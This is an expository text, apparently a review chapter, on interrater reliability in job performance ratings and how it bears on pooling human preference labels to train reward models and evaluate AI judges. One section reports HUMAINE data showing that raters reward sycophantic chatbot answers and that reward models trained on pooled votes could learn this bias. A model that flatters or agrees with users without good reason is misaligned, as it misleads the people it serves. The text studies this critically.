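In 2024 psychologists argued about which variance in job performance ratings counts as shared. Most employment tests can't predict a supervisor's quirks, because applicants take them before meeting their future supervisor. Foster and colleagues therefore argued that the fair way to judge a test is against the part of the ratings that depends only on the employee. Using studies in which supervisors, peers and subordinates rated the same people, they estimated that this part makes up about 25% of the variance.

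By this standard, a test that correlates 0.20 with ratings explains 4% of the total variance in ratings but 16% of the predictable part. Tests of mental ability, personality and emotional intelligence, combined with a structured interview, explained 16.4% of the total variance, or about two-thirds of the predictable part.

Sackett, Putka and Hoffman (2024) replied in *Same as it ever was* that 25% is far too low. That figure includes only what every kind of rater sees in an employee across every aspect of the job. Supervisors also agree with each other about things that peers don't see or don't value, and this agreement accounted for another 20% to 27% of the variance in the main study that Foster and colleagues relied on. A company that cares about supervisors' ratings has no reason to treat the supervisors' common view as error. If the study had included only supervisors, this view would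 have counted as shared variance.

Sackett and colleagues reanalysed that study's results and found that 67.7% of the variance between employees was reliable if only differences between raters counted as error, and 52.5% if differences between the questions on the rating form also counted. These figures are higher than 25% partly because their denominator excludes variance that has no effect on how employees compare with each other. If 67.7% of the variance is reliable, the test with a correlation of 0.20 explains only about 6% of the predictable variance.

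Other recent work also shows how much reliability depends on who does the rating. In *Meta-analytical estimates of interrater reliability for direct supervisor performance ratings*, Speer, Delacruz and colleagues (2023) objected to studies that paired a direct supervisor with a more senior leader who didn't supervise the employee. In the 22 samples where both raters were direct supervisors, reliability averaged 0.65. The average was 0.60 for ratings companies used in practice and 0.67 for ratings researchers requested, which fits Murphy and DeShon's point that supervisors' aims affect their ratings.

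*An Updated Meta-Analysis of the Interrater Reliability of Supervisory Performance Ratings* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) also found a reliability of 0.65, using 132 samples and a method that stops large studies from dominating the result. Winny Shen had led the 2014 defence of 0.52. Reliability was lower for managers (0.57) than for other employees (0.68), which may help explain the older estimate, since the people in Rothstein's large study were themselves supervisors. Zhou and colleagues recommend using a figure for the particular job or organization instead of any single average.

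### From supervisors to preference labels

AI researchers have adopted parts of this reasoning. *Judging with Confidence* defines the correct answer for an automated judge as an average over the population of raters. Wong and Paritosh check averaged labels by having a second panel rate the same items, which makes sense only if the members of the first panel are replaceable. But the stronger claims, that interrater reliability is the only proper coefficient and that a rater's lasting opinion is an error, come from personnel research and concern supervisors, so applying them to preference labels is an inference.

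The argument fits preference labels better than supervisors' ratings in one respect. Two supervisors may have seen different months of an employee's work, but two raters of the condolence notes read the same words, so more of their disagreement must come from the raters themselves.

The argument fits preference labels less well in another respect. An employee's performance exists apart from anyone's opinion of it, and supervisors who disagree are trying to describe the same thing. When two people disagree about which condolence note is more pleasant to receive, there may be nothing to describe beyond their preferences.

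### Bias that raters share

Shared variance includes anything that makes raters agree, whether or not it relates to quality. Foster and colleagues note that if supervisors share a bias against a group of employees, the bias raises the interrater reliability of their ratings. A shared taste for long answers would do the same for preference labels.

In the invented example, suppose that 0.25 of the shared variance of 0.40 reflects how much the outputs help the user, and the other 0.15 reflects a liking for length unrelated to helpfulness. Interrater reliability is still 0.40, and no one could detect the problem from the labels alone. One rater's score correlates with helpfulness at 0.50, the average of five raters at 0.69, and the average of the entire pool at 0.79. Adding raters makes the average a better guide to helpfulness, but even a perfect measurement of the pool's average would include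 the liking for length.

A defender of the pooled target can answer, as Schmidt and colleagues did, that this is a problem of validity. Intrarater reliability would not expose the bias either, so the bias is no reason to prefer it to interrater reliability. But the reply also means that a developer can't infer from high interrater reliability that the labels are good, only that other raters from the same pool would give similar ones.

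Personnel research has a similar limit. Viswesvaran, Schmidt and Ones (2005), in *Is there a general factor in ratings of job performance*, used 90 years of studies to test whether some employees do better across the board or only seem to. A general factor remained after they removed halo and three other sources of error, which is evidence that individual supervisors' halo does not explain all of the agreement among ratings. But if most supervisors overrate confident speakers, comparing supervisors with each other won't reveal that bias.

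Raters' preference for longer answers is an error only if the developer wants to know which answer would help people rather than which one they would choose. To detect that error, the developer needs evidence from outside the ratings, such as whether readers of the longer answer solved their problem more often. The developer could also have raters compare two answers with the same content, one of them padded. A consistent preference for the padded version would show that raters favor length itself. Subtracting the effect of length from every label would be riskier, since some answers are longer because they explain more.

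### Who belongs in the pool

The pooled target is undefined until someone specifies who could have done the rating. Foster and colleagues write that, in personnel research, a correction for interrater reliability estimates the average rating from an infinite number of supervisors selected, trained and socialized like the ones who took part. Similarly, if a vendor's staff spend a week learning to apply a chatbot developer's instructions, their preference labels estimate the judgment of everyone who might have taken that training. The chatbot's users haven't taken it and may well judge differently.

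Suppose half the pool in the invented example are grief counsellors and half are ordinary users. Of the rater-specific variance of 0.35, 0.10 comes from a consistent difference between the two groups and 0.25 from individual taste. The table shows how the reliability changes with the composition of the pool, even when each rater's preferences stay the same.

| Two raters of the same item | Variance they share | Correlation |
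|---|---|---|
| Both drawn from the mixed pool | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Both counsellors, or both ordinary users | 0.40 + 0.10 | 0.50 |
| One counsellor and one ordinary user | 0.40 − 0.10 | 0.30 |

The difference between the groups counts as error when the target is the mixed pool, but as signal when the target is a pool of counsellors. Foster and colleagues likewise treated the supervisors' common view as error, while Sackett and colleagues treated it as signal. The average counsellor's scores and the average user's scores correlate at 0.30 / 0.50, or 0.60. By Sheppard's formula, the two groups would favour different outputs in about 30% of pairs. Adding more counsellors, however many, would not make their labels an accurate record of what users prefer.

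In the personnel data, too, most disagreement about particular employees is between kinds of rater. Foster and colleagues cite an estimate that differences among individual raters of the same kind, such as two managers, account for only 5% to 8% of the variance, far less than differences between managers, peers and subordinates. If preference labels have a similar structure, choosing the right group may matter more than how many people the developer hires from it. This has yet to be tested on preference labels, and personnel data can't settle it.

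Having to name the pool is no objection to the pooled target. Every survey has to define its population, and the shared-variance argument applies once the developer has done so. But defining the pool also gives the developer a way to manipulate the result, because hiring like-minded people raises interrater reliability by excluding those who would have disagreed. In the extreme case, a pool that contains only Vera has no disagreement between raters, so everything she reports consistently counts as signal and the pooled target is the same as her own stable preference.

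The developer therefore needs to justify the choice of pool on grounds other than the reliability it produces. Shen and colleagues suggest choosing supervisors by asking who the system is meant to benefit. For the tone of a condolence note, this suggests a pool of people who send and receive such notes. Medical advice is meant to benefit patients, but they often can't tell whether it is right, so doctors' judgment may serve their interests better.

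Even if the pool is restricted to experts, its members can disagree, as the three psychiatrists in Jafari and colleagues' study did. The average rating across all psychiatrists would still exist, but three people would give only a poor estimate of it.

### Raters who know different things

Murphy and DeShon's point about supervisors who see different work applies to some preference labels. Suppose five programmers compare two pieces of code. Four of them read the code and prefer A because it is tidier. The fifth runs both versions, finds that A crashes, and prefers B. The fifth programmer's disagreement is rater-specific variance, which counts as error under the shared-variance argument, even though only that programmer took the crash into account.

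Averaging will not recover information that only a few raters have. If one programmer in five runs the code, a larger panel will only give a more precise estimate of what a mostly uninformed pool thinks. Dawid and Skene's method could make the estimate worse, because the programmer who ran the code would look the least accurate.

The defender's best reply is to change the rating conditions. If everyone in the pool has to run the code first, they can all see the crash, and its effect moves from the rater-specific variance to the shared variance. Research on supervisors gives this some support. Jackson and colleagues cite work by Burke and colleagues in fields such as healthcare and workplace safety, where two raters typically watch the same person at the same time in the same setting. Their reliability is around 0.8, well above the usual figures for supervisors. But these jobs may also be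 easier to rate, so the shared viewpoint may not explain the whole difference.

Raters with the same information would probably still disagree a lot, since the researchers in TASTE differed more often over expectations and priorities than over something one of them had missed.

Changing the rating conditions also means giving up part of the original argument. The developer accepts that the fifth programmer was right and the rest of the pool was wrong, then redefines the pool so that its average is correct. The developer had to know something about code to make that change, because the labels alone don't show whether a rater found a crash or merely dislikes the indentation. Murphy and DeShon seem to have the better case on this point, because someone has to ask the raters why they disagreed before treating rater-specific variance as error.

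### An average that nobody holds

Suppose half the pool scores the condolence notes −2, a strong preference for the plain one, and the other half scores them +2. The pooled target is then 0, a tie, although nobody in the pool thinks the notes are equally good. Each rater's consistent score counts as an error of two points.

The defender can reply that an average can be useful without matching any one person's view. It is the single score with the smallest average squared distance from everyone's views, so it is a sensible guide when one output has to serve readers whose tastes are unknown. This is the case for a company choosing a standard condolence message for its website, or an employer whose new employee could end up under any of several supervisors.

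The reply fails when the developer knows who will read the output. Foster and colleagues make this objection on behalf of small businesses. A sole proprietor who will work with the new employee every day should want to know who they would rate highly, not who the average supervisor would. Foster and colleagues also suggest that large companies could first hire people for the qualities that all supervisors value, then match each one to a supervisor who values their particular strengths. This matching relies on the variance that an interrater correction treats as error.

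The invented example gives an idea of how much a developer could gain by doing the same for users. The pool's average accounts for 0.40 / 0.75, or 53%, of the variance in people's stable views. If the scores follow a normal distribution, a perfect predictor of the pooled target would choose the output that a given person consistently prefers in about 76% of pairs. A standard message on a website can't accommodate the person's preferences in the other 24%, but an assistant that writes for one person can learn them from that person's own labels.

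## What a reward model learns from raters who disagree

An assistant can learn one person's taste only if the developer keeps that person's labels separate from everyone else's. Most developers instead pool labels from hundreds or thousands of people and fit one reward model to all of them. The fitting method then determines which target the model learns, even if nobody chose that target.

### The Bradley–Terry model

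Training a reward model on comparisons requires a rule that connects the scores of two outputs, called rewards, to a choice. The usual rule is the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

$$P(\text{A over B}) = \sigma(r_A - r_B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

If the two rewards are equal, the predicted chance of choosing A is 50%. If A's reward is higher by 1, the chance is 73%, and if it is higher by 4, the chance is 98%. A's reward minus B's is the log-odds of choosing A, which is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the chance of A to the chance of B.

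Training adjusts the rewards to make the observed labels as probable as possible. Suppose a share $\bar p$ of the labels for a pair favours A, and let $\Delta$ be the difference $r_A - r_B$. The quantity to minimize is

$$L(\Delta) = -\bar p \, \ln \sigma(\Delta) - (1 - \bar p) \ln\big(1 - \sigma(\Delta)\big)$$

Its slope is $\sigma(\Delta) - \bar p$, so the minimum comes where the predicted chance of A equals the share of labels for A:

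$$\Delta = \ln \frac{\bar p}{1 - \bar p}$$

When raters differ, $\bar p$ is the average of their individual probabilities of choosing A (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026, *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*). This average is the pooled target, so the fitted reward difference is its log-odds.

A developer who collects only one label per pair, from a randomly drawn rater, is still aiming at the pooled share of raters who prefer each response. A single label is a very noisy estimate of that share, but a reward model learns from thousands of similar pairs, so the noise largely averages out. If some raters supply ten times as many labels as others, their preferences count ten times as much.

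### A majority that loses

Suppose 60% of raters lean towards the plain condolence note, A, with log-odds of 1, and 40% lean towards the warmer note, B, with log-odds of 4. A rater in the first group chooses A 73.1% of the time, and a rater in the second group chooses it 1.8% of the time. The pooled share for A is

$$0.6 \times 0.731 + 0.4 \times 0.018 = 0.446$$

The fitted difference is $\ln(0.446/0.554)$, or −0.22. The reward model therefore ranks B higher, although most raters have a stable preference for A.

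The minority wins because its members choose more consistently. Each group moves the pooled share away from 50% by its proportion of the pool multiplied by the distance of its own choices from 50%. The majority moves it 0.6 × 0.231, or about 0.14, towards A, and the minority moves it 0.4 × 0.482, or about 0.19, towards B. If the minority chose B only 80% of the time, A would win.

The fitted value also doesn't match any individual rater. A rater with that value would find the two notes almost equally good and choose A 44.6% of the time, but everyone in this pool clearly prefers one of them.

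Three reasonable ways to summarize the pool give different answers:

| Summary of the pool | Value | Preferred note |
|---|---|---|
| Share of raters who lean towards A | 60% | A |
| Share of choices that go to A | 44.6% (log-odds −0.22) | B |
| Average of the raters' log-odds for A | −1.0 | B, by a wider margin |

Which summary is best depends on why the minority is more consistent. If the minority cares more about the choice, the average of the log-odds may be the fairest summary, and the fitted model understates the minority's preference. But the minority may also be consistent because it follows a simple rule, such as always picking the longer note, while the majority weighs several considerations and wavers. The fitted model then favors the raters with cruder judgment.

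Pooled choices can also give strong preferences too little weight. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) gives a hypothetical case in which a chatbot advises students on applying to college. Most users come from well-off families and would mildly prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students. A minority badly needs the information. Suppose 80% prefer to leave it out with log-odds of 1, and 20% prefer to include it with log-odds of 10. The average log-odds favour including it by 1.2, but 58% of the choices favour leaving it out. A person can't choose an output more than 100% of the time, so beyond a certain point a stronger preference adds almost nothing to the pooled share.

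### When there are more than two outputs

Siththaranjan and colleagues proved in 2023 that with many outputs, the fitted rewards from this fitting rank them by their Borda count, provided there are enough comparisons and they cover all pairs equally. An output's Borda count is its average chance of beating each of the others. The name comes from a voting rule that gives candidates points for their place on each ballot.

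A Borda ranking of two outputs can depend on a third. Suppose the comparison also includes a long, florid note, C. This time the raters always follow their own rankings, which are A, B, C for 60% of them and B, C, A for the other 40%. A beats each of the other notes 60% of the time, so its average win rate is 60%. B beats A 40% of the time and always beats C, so its average is 70%. The fitted model therefore ranks B first, although most raters prefer A to B and most prefer A to C. Without C in the data, it would rank A first.

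*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists this failure among the known weaknesses of Borda voting that reward models inherit. The developer's choice of which outputs to compare can therefore change the result, even if no rater changes their mind.

Sometimes no set of rewards fits the pool's preferences. Suppose three equal groups rank the notes A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. Each rater's preferences are transitive, but two-thirds of raters prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. To match these shares, A's reward would have to be 0.69 higher than B's, B's 0.69 higher than C's, and C's 0.69 higher than A's, which is impossible. The best-fitting reward model gives all three notes the same reward and predicts 50% for every pair.

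Dong and colleagues argue that a more capable reward model can make this problem worse. A crude model can't tell some outputs apart, so it loses information about what people prefer. A finer model recovers that information but also has to fit more of the cycles in the pooled choices. In tests on three real preference datasets, total error was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail.

Pooled fitting can still be useful despite these problems. Siththaranjan and colleagues also proved that it ranks outputs by their average value to raters if raters' tastes vary around that average in the same way for every output. The risk of misranking is greatest for outputs like the Pell Grant advice, which matter far more to some people than to others.

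### What choices alone can't reveal

A developer can't learn the average strength of preference from choices alone, however many there are. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can always recover even the ranking by average value from comparisons alone. Knowing which rater made each choice would help. In *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) showed that training one chatbot for everyone on the average reward across types of user requires extra information about the raters. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) shows that hidden types of rater can be identified from rankings of three or more outputs, but not from choices between two.

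*Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) proposes recording how long each choice takes. It uses a standard psychological model in which evidence for the two options builds up until it reaches a threshold, and builds up faster when the preference is stronger. A rater can therefore be consistent because they have a strong preference or because they are cautious and have a high threshold. Only the product of preference strength and threshold can be inferred from the choices alone, but response times help to separate them.

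The response-time method needs no rater identities and works even if each person makes only one choice. The researchers tested it on 13,793 choices by 98 people between a smaller sum of money today and a larger one later. They compared each method's estimate with the average of separate estimates for the 98 people. The pooled Bradley–Terry fit levelled off at a similarity of about 0.993, where 1 is a perfect match, and the response-time method reached about 0.998.

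The gain is small, and the task is much simpler than comparing two chatbot answers. Raters of long answers spend much of their time reading. The method also assumes that all raters have the same threshold. Standard preference datasets don't record response times, so nobody can yet run the same test on them.

### Adjusting the scores for each rater

If the developer knows who gave each label, the target can shift from the pool towards the individual. Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, keeps one shared reward model and adjusts its scores for each rater. The method needs a stable identity for each rater and several numerical ratings from that person. It has three steps:

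1. Train a reward model on everyone's pooled preferences.
2. For each rater, fit a straight line that converts the model's reward into that person's scores. The line has an offset, which reflects how generous the rater is, and a slope, which reflects how widely the rater spreads the scores.
3. Move each rater's offset and slope part of the way towards the group average, and further if they rest on little data.

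Statisticians call the third step shrinkage. The weight on the rater's own estimate is

$$\omega = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + V}$$

where $\tau^2$ is the true variance between raters and $V$ is the error variance of this rater's estimate. The formula has the same form as a reliability. Suppose offsets have a true variance of 100 and Vera's estimated offset, 12 points above average, has an error variance of 100. The weight is 0.5, so the method counts her as 6 points above average. With four times as many ratings, the error variance falls to 25, the weight rises to 0.8 and the figure becomes 9.6.

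Raj tested this on scores from 1,394 people in PRISM. The table shows the typical error in predicting held-out scores.

| Method | Typical error (points out of 100) | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| One line for everyone | 25.52 | – |
| A separate line for each rater | 23.73 | 7.0% |
| Separate lines with shrinkage | 23.33 | 8.6% |

Most of the improvement comes from treating raters separately. Shrinkage matters more when data are scarce. Shrunken lines do better than the single line once a rater has given five ratings, while unshrunk lines need about 20 ratings per rater to match it. At around three ratings per rater, even the shrunken lines do worse than the single line.

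The gain has little bearing on preference labels. Adjusting only the offsets cut the error by 7.5%, and adjusting only the slopes cut it by 0.7%. The offsets are the raters' leniency, which cancels out when one person compares two outputs. Positive slopes don't change the order of the outputs either. The reward model therefore picked the preferred output in 68.3% of pairs both before and after the adjustment.

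The slopes can still change how confident the model is about a pair, which matters because training depends on the size of reward differences. Raj reports that a measure of error in the predicted probabilities fell by 5.7%, but the median pair hardly changed. Raj attributes the gain to a few people with unusual offsets, which is puzzling because offsets should cancel.

This method aims to predict each rater's own scores, but its predictions for a rater with few ratings stay close to the group's view. It improved predictions for 72% of raters and worsened them for the other 28%. Raj warns that if people from underrepresented groups have given fewer ratings, the method will pull its predictions for them closer to the average than its predictions for others.

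### A model for each person

Adjusting a rater's offset and slope can't represent a difference in taste. If the shared reward model scores the plain note above the warm one, any adjustment with a positive slope keeps that order, so Vera would still get a plain note. The model can learn that she prefers warmth only if the reward depends on who is reading.

The simplest design is to train a separate reward model for each rater, using only that rater's labels. Each model's target is the rater's stable preference. In the invented example, a perfect personal model would match 83% of a rater's labels, compared with 72% for a perfect model of the pool.

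Echenique and colleagues point out that large preference datasets often have anonymous raters or too few comparisons from each one. This makes it difficult to learn a separate reward model for each rater. Even the two numbers that describe a line take about 20 ratings per person to estimate usefully, and a full reward model has far more parameters.

Personalized systems therefore also use data from other people. P-GenRM, which Raj describes, sorts users into typical profiles and predicts from the matching profile. It predicted PRISM scores more accurately than PEBS under the same test, but it needs extra computation for each prediction. It predicts what people like Vera would prefer, so its target lies between a single person and the whole pool.

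Personalization is still far from reliable. Raj cites a benchmark of individual users' preferences on which the best of the leading reward models was right 75.9% of the time. Raj also cites a test in which reward models' accuracy at predicting people's choices correlated only weakly with the quality of the personalized answers they produced when used in training (rank correlations of 0.08 to 0.31).

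### Weighting raters and pairs by agreement

Other methods keep a single target for everyone and try to remove what they classify as noise. In *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (ICML 2026), Huang, Zong and colleagues object that standard training treats a 3-to-2 vote exactly like a 5-to-0 vote. Their method, RGPO, needs several labels per pair and ideally the identity of each rater.

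RGPO first applies Dawid and Skene's procedure, with a tie as a third possible answer. It drops pairs whose estimated answer is a tie, then weights each remaining pair according to how much the more reliable raters agree. Finally, it trains the chatbot on the weighted pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO) or a similar method. DPO uses the Bradley–Terry formula but trains the chatbot without a separate reward model.

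The weights are fairly mild. With five equally reliable raters, a pair gets a weight of 0.88 if they are unanimous and 0.51 if they split 3 to 2. A harsher version that gave such split votes almost no weight did no better than ordinary DPO on the AlpacaEval 2 benchmark. Dropping ties has a larger effect, because RGPO classified 29% of the pairs in one dataset and 32% in the other as ties, compared with about 12% under simple voting.

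Huang and colleagues trained two small chatbots on two datasets with three training methods. RGPO improved 32 of the 36 benchmark results and lowered the other four. For example, when Llama-3-8B-Instruct was trained with DPO on the MultiPref dataset, RGPO raised its length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 35.6% to 38.3% and its win rate on Arena-Hard from 43.7% to 46.6%.

AI judges decide the winners in both benchmarks, so these results don't show whether the chatbot moved closer to what the pool of raters wanted or whether anyone's preferences counted for less.

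The second dataset, HelpSteer2, doesn't identify its raters, so the researchers treated the first label in every list as coming from one rater, the second as coming from another, and so on. RGPO still improved most results. Huang and colleagues conclude that the positions reflect real differences in how people rated. But if each position mixes labels from many people, part of the benefit probably comes from dropping contested pairs rather than from identifying unreliable raters.

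Like Dawid and Skene's procedure, RGPO assumes that each pair has one true preference, so Vera would get a low reliability score for liking warm notes. The researchers describe the true preference as a statistical summary and say they don't mean to impose a single correct answer. On MultiPref, the lowest scores went mainly to people who had labelled very few pairs, so those scores reflected a lack of data more than carelessness. *RE-PO* (2025) describes a related method that also identified a group of low-reliability raters among the same 227 people and gave their labels less weight. Without repeated labels, neither method can distinguish unusual taste from carelessness.

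*Aggregate-then-Calibrate for Human-centered Assessment with Theoretical Guarantees* (2026) describes models that give each rater $j$ a consistency parameter $\gamma_j$ within the Bradley–Terry formula:

$$P_j(\text{A over B}) = \sigma\big(\gamma_j (r_A - r_B)\big)$$

This would be a natural way to stop consistent raters from dominating, but only if everyone ranks the outputs in the same order. In the 60/40 example, one group would need a positive $\gamma$ and the other a negative one, as if that group always chose the output it thought was worse.

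*How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?* (Yeh, Tao and colleagues, 2024) offers some evidence on whether disagreement usually comes from error. The researchers compared labels in Anthropic's 2022 dataset with scores from eight highly ranked reward models. For about 7% of the labels, all eight models scored the other output higher. The researchers examined a sample of these in which new annotators also rejected the original label, and judged 64% to be plain mistakes. But where the new annotators disagreed among themselves, only 2% of cases were plain mistakes, and nearly all the rest involved subjective questions, different criteria or different thresholds for a good answer.

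These shares come from a small sample that the researchers classified by hand. They suggest that a label almost all other raters disagree with is often a mistake, but that when a panel splits over a pair, the raters usually have a real difference of opinion. RGPO gives less weight to both cases.

### Judging styles and sycophancy in HUMAINE

The best method depends partly on how raters differ. HUMAINE, a large ongoing study, has data on this from the general population of the United Kingdom and the United States. Prolific, which runs the study, sells access to raters, so it has a commercial interest in showing that careful human feedback is valuable.

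*Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) describes the design. A participant chats with two anonymous models about any topic, and each message goes to both. After at least three exchanges, the participant picks the better model, or calls a tie, overall and on four qualities: task performance, communication style, the flow of the interaction, and trust and ethics. Prolific's *The State of HUMAINE* covers data up to June 2026, with 51 models, 23,707 people and 50,769 votes with an overall winner.

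Prolific classified these votes by how the answers on the four qualities related to the overall choice. In about 42%, nearly all the answers favoured the same model. In 41%, some qualities favoured the chosen model and the others were tied, and in 17% at least one quality favoured the losing model. When votes were sorted into finer categories of this kind, the 9,681 people with at least two comparisons repeated the same category 2.7 times as often as chance would predict.

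A rater's judging style describes how they fill in the form, so it can be stable even if their preferences between models are not. Someone who clicks the same column for every question would also look very consistent. When Prolific added information about individual raters to its predictions of which model would win, accuracy barely moved from about 66%. The other 34% of choices, which it predicted wrongly, could reflect personal taste or momentary error. Prolific plans to find out which by repeating comparisons with the same people, but has not yet done so.

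Prolific also reports that age, country, education and ethnicity together explain only about 1% of how people judge. That figure comes from a measure of engagement, how much people wrote in optional comments, but the link between demographics and judging style was similarly weak. Raj's results for PRISM also show a weak link. Of six characteristics, only gender was clearly related to raters' offsets, and it explained 1.8% of the variance. Adjusting a reward model for demographic groups would therefore be a poor substitute for learning about individuals.

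Demographics can still matter for the pool as a whole. In the earlier HUMAINE data, Petrova and colleagues found that a model's rank in an age group differed from its overall rank by an average of 2.8 places out of 28. Small tendencies that are weak predictors of any one person's preferences can add up across thousands of people, so a pool of young raters may produce a different reward model from a pool of older ones.

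Pooling votes can also exaggerate a bias, as it does in the HUMAINE data. An AI model scored each side of a conversation for sycophancy, or how much it flattered or agreed with the user without good reason. In the pooled votes, the more sycophantic side's odds of winning rose by a factor of 1.33 for each standard deviation of difference. After Prolific accounted for each model's overall strength, the factor fell to 1.12. In an otherwise even contest, a side that was one standard deviation more sycophantic would win 57% of the time by the first figure and 53% by the second, so its apparent advantage is more than twice as large in the pooled data.

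The inflation comes from pooling votes about different models, not from pooling different raters. Pooling inflates the figure only if the more sycophantic models tend to win for reasons other than sycophancy. Prolific attributes the inflation to weak models that happen to be sycophantic, but that would lower the figure, because weak models lose more often.

Prolific warns that a reward model trained on the pooled votes would learn the inflated bonus, but it didn't train one to check. A reward model's input includes the whole conversation, so the model may capture some of the other reasons for the votes and attribute less to sycophancy. The smaller effect would remain even with shrinkage, personal models or extra raters, because raters in general seem to share this preference.

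### From reliable labels to better outputs

Developers train on labels to get outputs that people judge to be better. Choi, Nam and Lee (2026), in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, tested how well the labels' reliability predicts that improvement. They took a fixed set of outputs that several people had rated and gradually shifted weight towards those that scored highly on a proxy, which is any score that stands in for human judgment, such as a reward model's. They then calculated how much the average human rating rose.

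For a small shift of size $d$ (measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution has moved from another), the gain is approximately

$$\text{gain} \approx A\sqrt{d} + B\,d \qquad \text{with} \qquad A = \sqrt{2}\;\rho\,\sigma_J$$

Here $\sigma_J$ is the standard deviation of the human ratings across outputs, and $\rho$ is the correlation between those ratings and the proxy. $B$ describes how the gain curves as the shift grows. It is usually negative if the outputs with the highest proxy scores are no better than those with fairly high scores.

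Reliability predicts $A$ only when the proxy equals the human rating plus unrelated noise. The scores of another rater from the same pool roughly fit this description. In the invented example, selecting by one rater's scores gives a predicted gain of 0.18 at $d = 0.10$, if we ignore $B$. Selecting by the average of five raters gives 0.25. The gain here is proportional to the square root of the labels' reliability, so more reliable labels do help.

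The errors of a reward model or an AI judge may not be unrelated noise. Choi and colleagues compared their forecast with one that assumed the special case always held and so used only the spread of the human ratings and the proxy scores. The table gives the average error of each forecast at $d = 0.10$. The scales differ between rows.

| Ratings and proxy | Average actual gain | Error of the full forecast | Error of the reliability-only forecast |
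|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, one human rater as proxy | 0.215 | 0.017 | 0.088 |
| Summaries, GPT-4o as proxy | 0.068 | 0.012 | 0.151 |
| Translations, one human rater as proxy | 0.852 | 0.085 | 0.623 |
| Stories, one human rater as proxy | 0.333 | 0.015 | 0.021 |

For the stories, reliability alone was almost enough to predict the gain. For GPT-4o, the reliability-only forecast missed by more than twice the actual gain, so predicting no gain would have been more accurate. When the researchers used random numbers as the proxy, that forecast still predicted a large gain. The actual gain was close to zero on average, because reliable human ratings can't make up for a proxy that measures something else.

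Reliability also doesn't determine $B$. Two proxies can have the same overall correlation with human ratings but differ among their highest-scoring outputs, which optimization favours most. Including $B$ reduced the forecast error by 6% to 34%, though for the stories the improvement could have been due to chance.

The study covers only mild optimization. Generating two outputs and keeping the one with the higher score corresponds to a shift of about 0.19, nearly twice the largest shift in the main tests. The researchers also trained a small chatbot with DPO and got about half the gain that an ideal shift of the same size would have produced, though they measured that gain with another reward model rather than with people. All the human data were numerical ratings, and the researchers leave preference labels to future work.

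## Scoring models and automated judges against human labels

Developers test reward models and AI judges by comparing their scores with human ratings. The result depends on the ratings as well as the model, so the same model can look better than a person against one set of human labels and well short of perfect against another.

### Three scores for one model

Suppose the five raters in the invented example each score every item once, and a model's scores correlate at 0.80 with the pooled target. The developer can't observe this correlation because nobody has asked the whole pool, so the developer has to test the model against the five raters.

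The simplest procedure is to hold out one rater, correlate that rater's scores with the model's scores and with each of the other raters' scores, and repeat this for every rater. "Human level" here means how well one rater predicts another. The average correlation is 0.51 for the model and 0.40 for a human rater.

In a leave-one-out comparison, the developer removes one of the five raters and averages the other four raters' scores. The developer then correlates this average with the removed rater's scores and with the model's scores, and repeats this for every rater. "Human level" here means how well one rater predicts the consensus of the others. The model's correlation is 0.68 and a human's is 0.54.

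The developer can also average all five raters' labels and estimate the reliability of that average. The model's correlation with the average is 0.70, which should be compared with the ceiling of 0.88. A perfect predictor of the pooled target would reach that ceiling, but no single rater does.

| Human labels | Model's correlation | Comparison figure | Apparent result |
|---|---|---|---|
| One held-out rater | 0.51 | 0.40 (another rater) | Better than a human |
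| Average of the four remaining raters | 0.68 | 0.54 (the rater left out) | Better than a human |
| Average of all five raters | 0.70 | 0.88 (a perfect predictor) | 80% of the ceiling |

If the raters make choices instead of giving scores, the model matches a held-out rater on about 67% of pairs. Two raters match each other on only 63%, and even a perfect predictor of the pooled target would match a held-out rater on only 72%.

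### Beating every rater

The model predicts the pooled target better than any one of the five raters does, but worse than their average does. A single rater's scores correlate with the target at 0.63, while the average of two raters correlates at 0.76, of three at 0.82 and of five at 0.88. The model's correlation of 0.80 falls between those for two and three raters, so a developer who replaced the panel of five with it would get worse estimates.

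Even a model that reached the ceiling would only have reproduced the pool's opinion, including any bias that the raters share.

A leave-one-out comparison can hide the model's advantage if the developer forgets to remove the rater from the average. The rater's scores are then compared with an average that includes them, which raises the human figure in the example from 0.54 to 0.72. The model, at 0.70, then seems to fall just short of human level.

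The 77% human figure for TASTE also measures how often other researchers matched one person's choices, so a good enough model could exceed it.

In their study of how people link physical attributes with gender, Wan and colleagues call both the leave-one-out figure and the true ceiling "noise ceilings", but several of the 16 language models they tested matched or exceeded the leave-one-out figure. The best, Claude Opus 4.6, had an average correlation of 0.669 with the mean human ratings, which were based on about 17 people's answers for each attribute and gender.

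Reference figures also matter for comparing scores across categories. GPT-4o's correlation was lowest for non-binary people (0.57, against 0.63 for men and 0.74 for women), but the human raters also agreed least about non-binary people. Wan and colleagues conclude that the models as a group match human associations less well for men than for the other two categories. For a model like GPT-4o, which scored higher for men than for non-binary people, that conclusion makes sense only relative to how far the raters agreed.

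Correlations also don't measure how a model uses the scale. Most of the models kept to the middle of the seven-point scale, while people used the ends much more. For the associations with women, the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3 8B had a lower correlation than the untuned version (0.49 against 0.58), but its typical error was much smaller (1.75 points against 2.72). A developer would choose the untuned version to get the order right, but the tuned one to get scores close to human scores.

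### Correcting for noise in the labels

To estimate a model's correlation with the target itself, a developer can divide by the ceiling, the same correction as for employment tests:

$$r_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{r_{\text{observed}}}{\sqrt{R}}$$

Psychologists call this "correction for attenuation" because noise weakens, or attenuates, a correlation. In the invented example, dividing 0.70 by 0.88 recovers the model's true correlation of 0.80.

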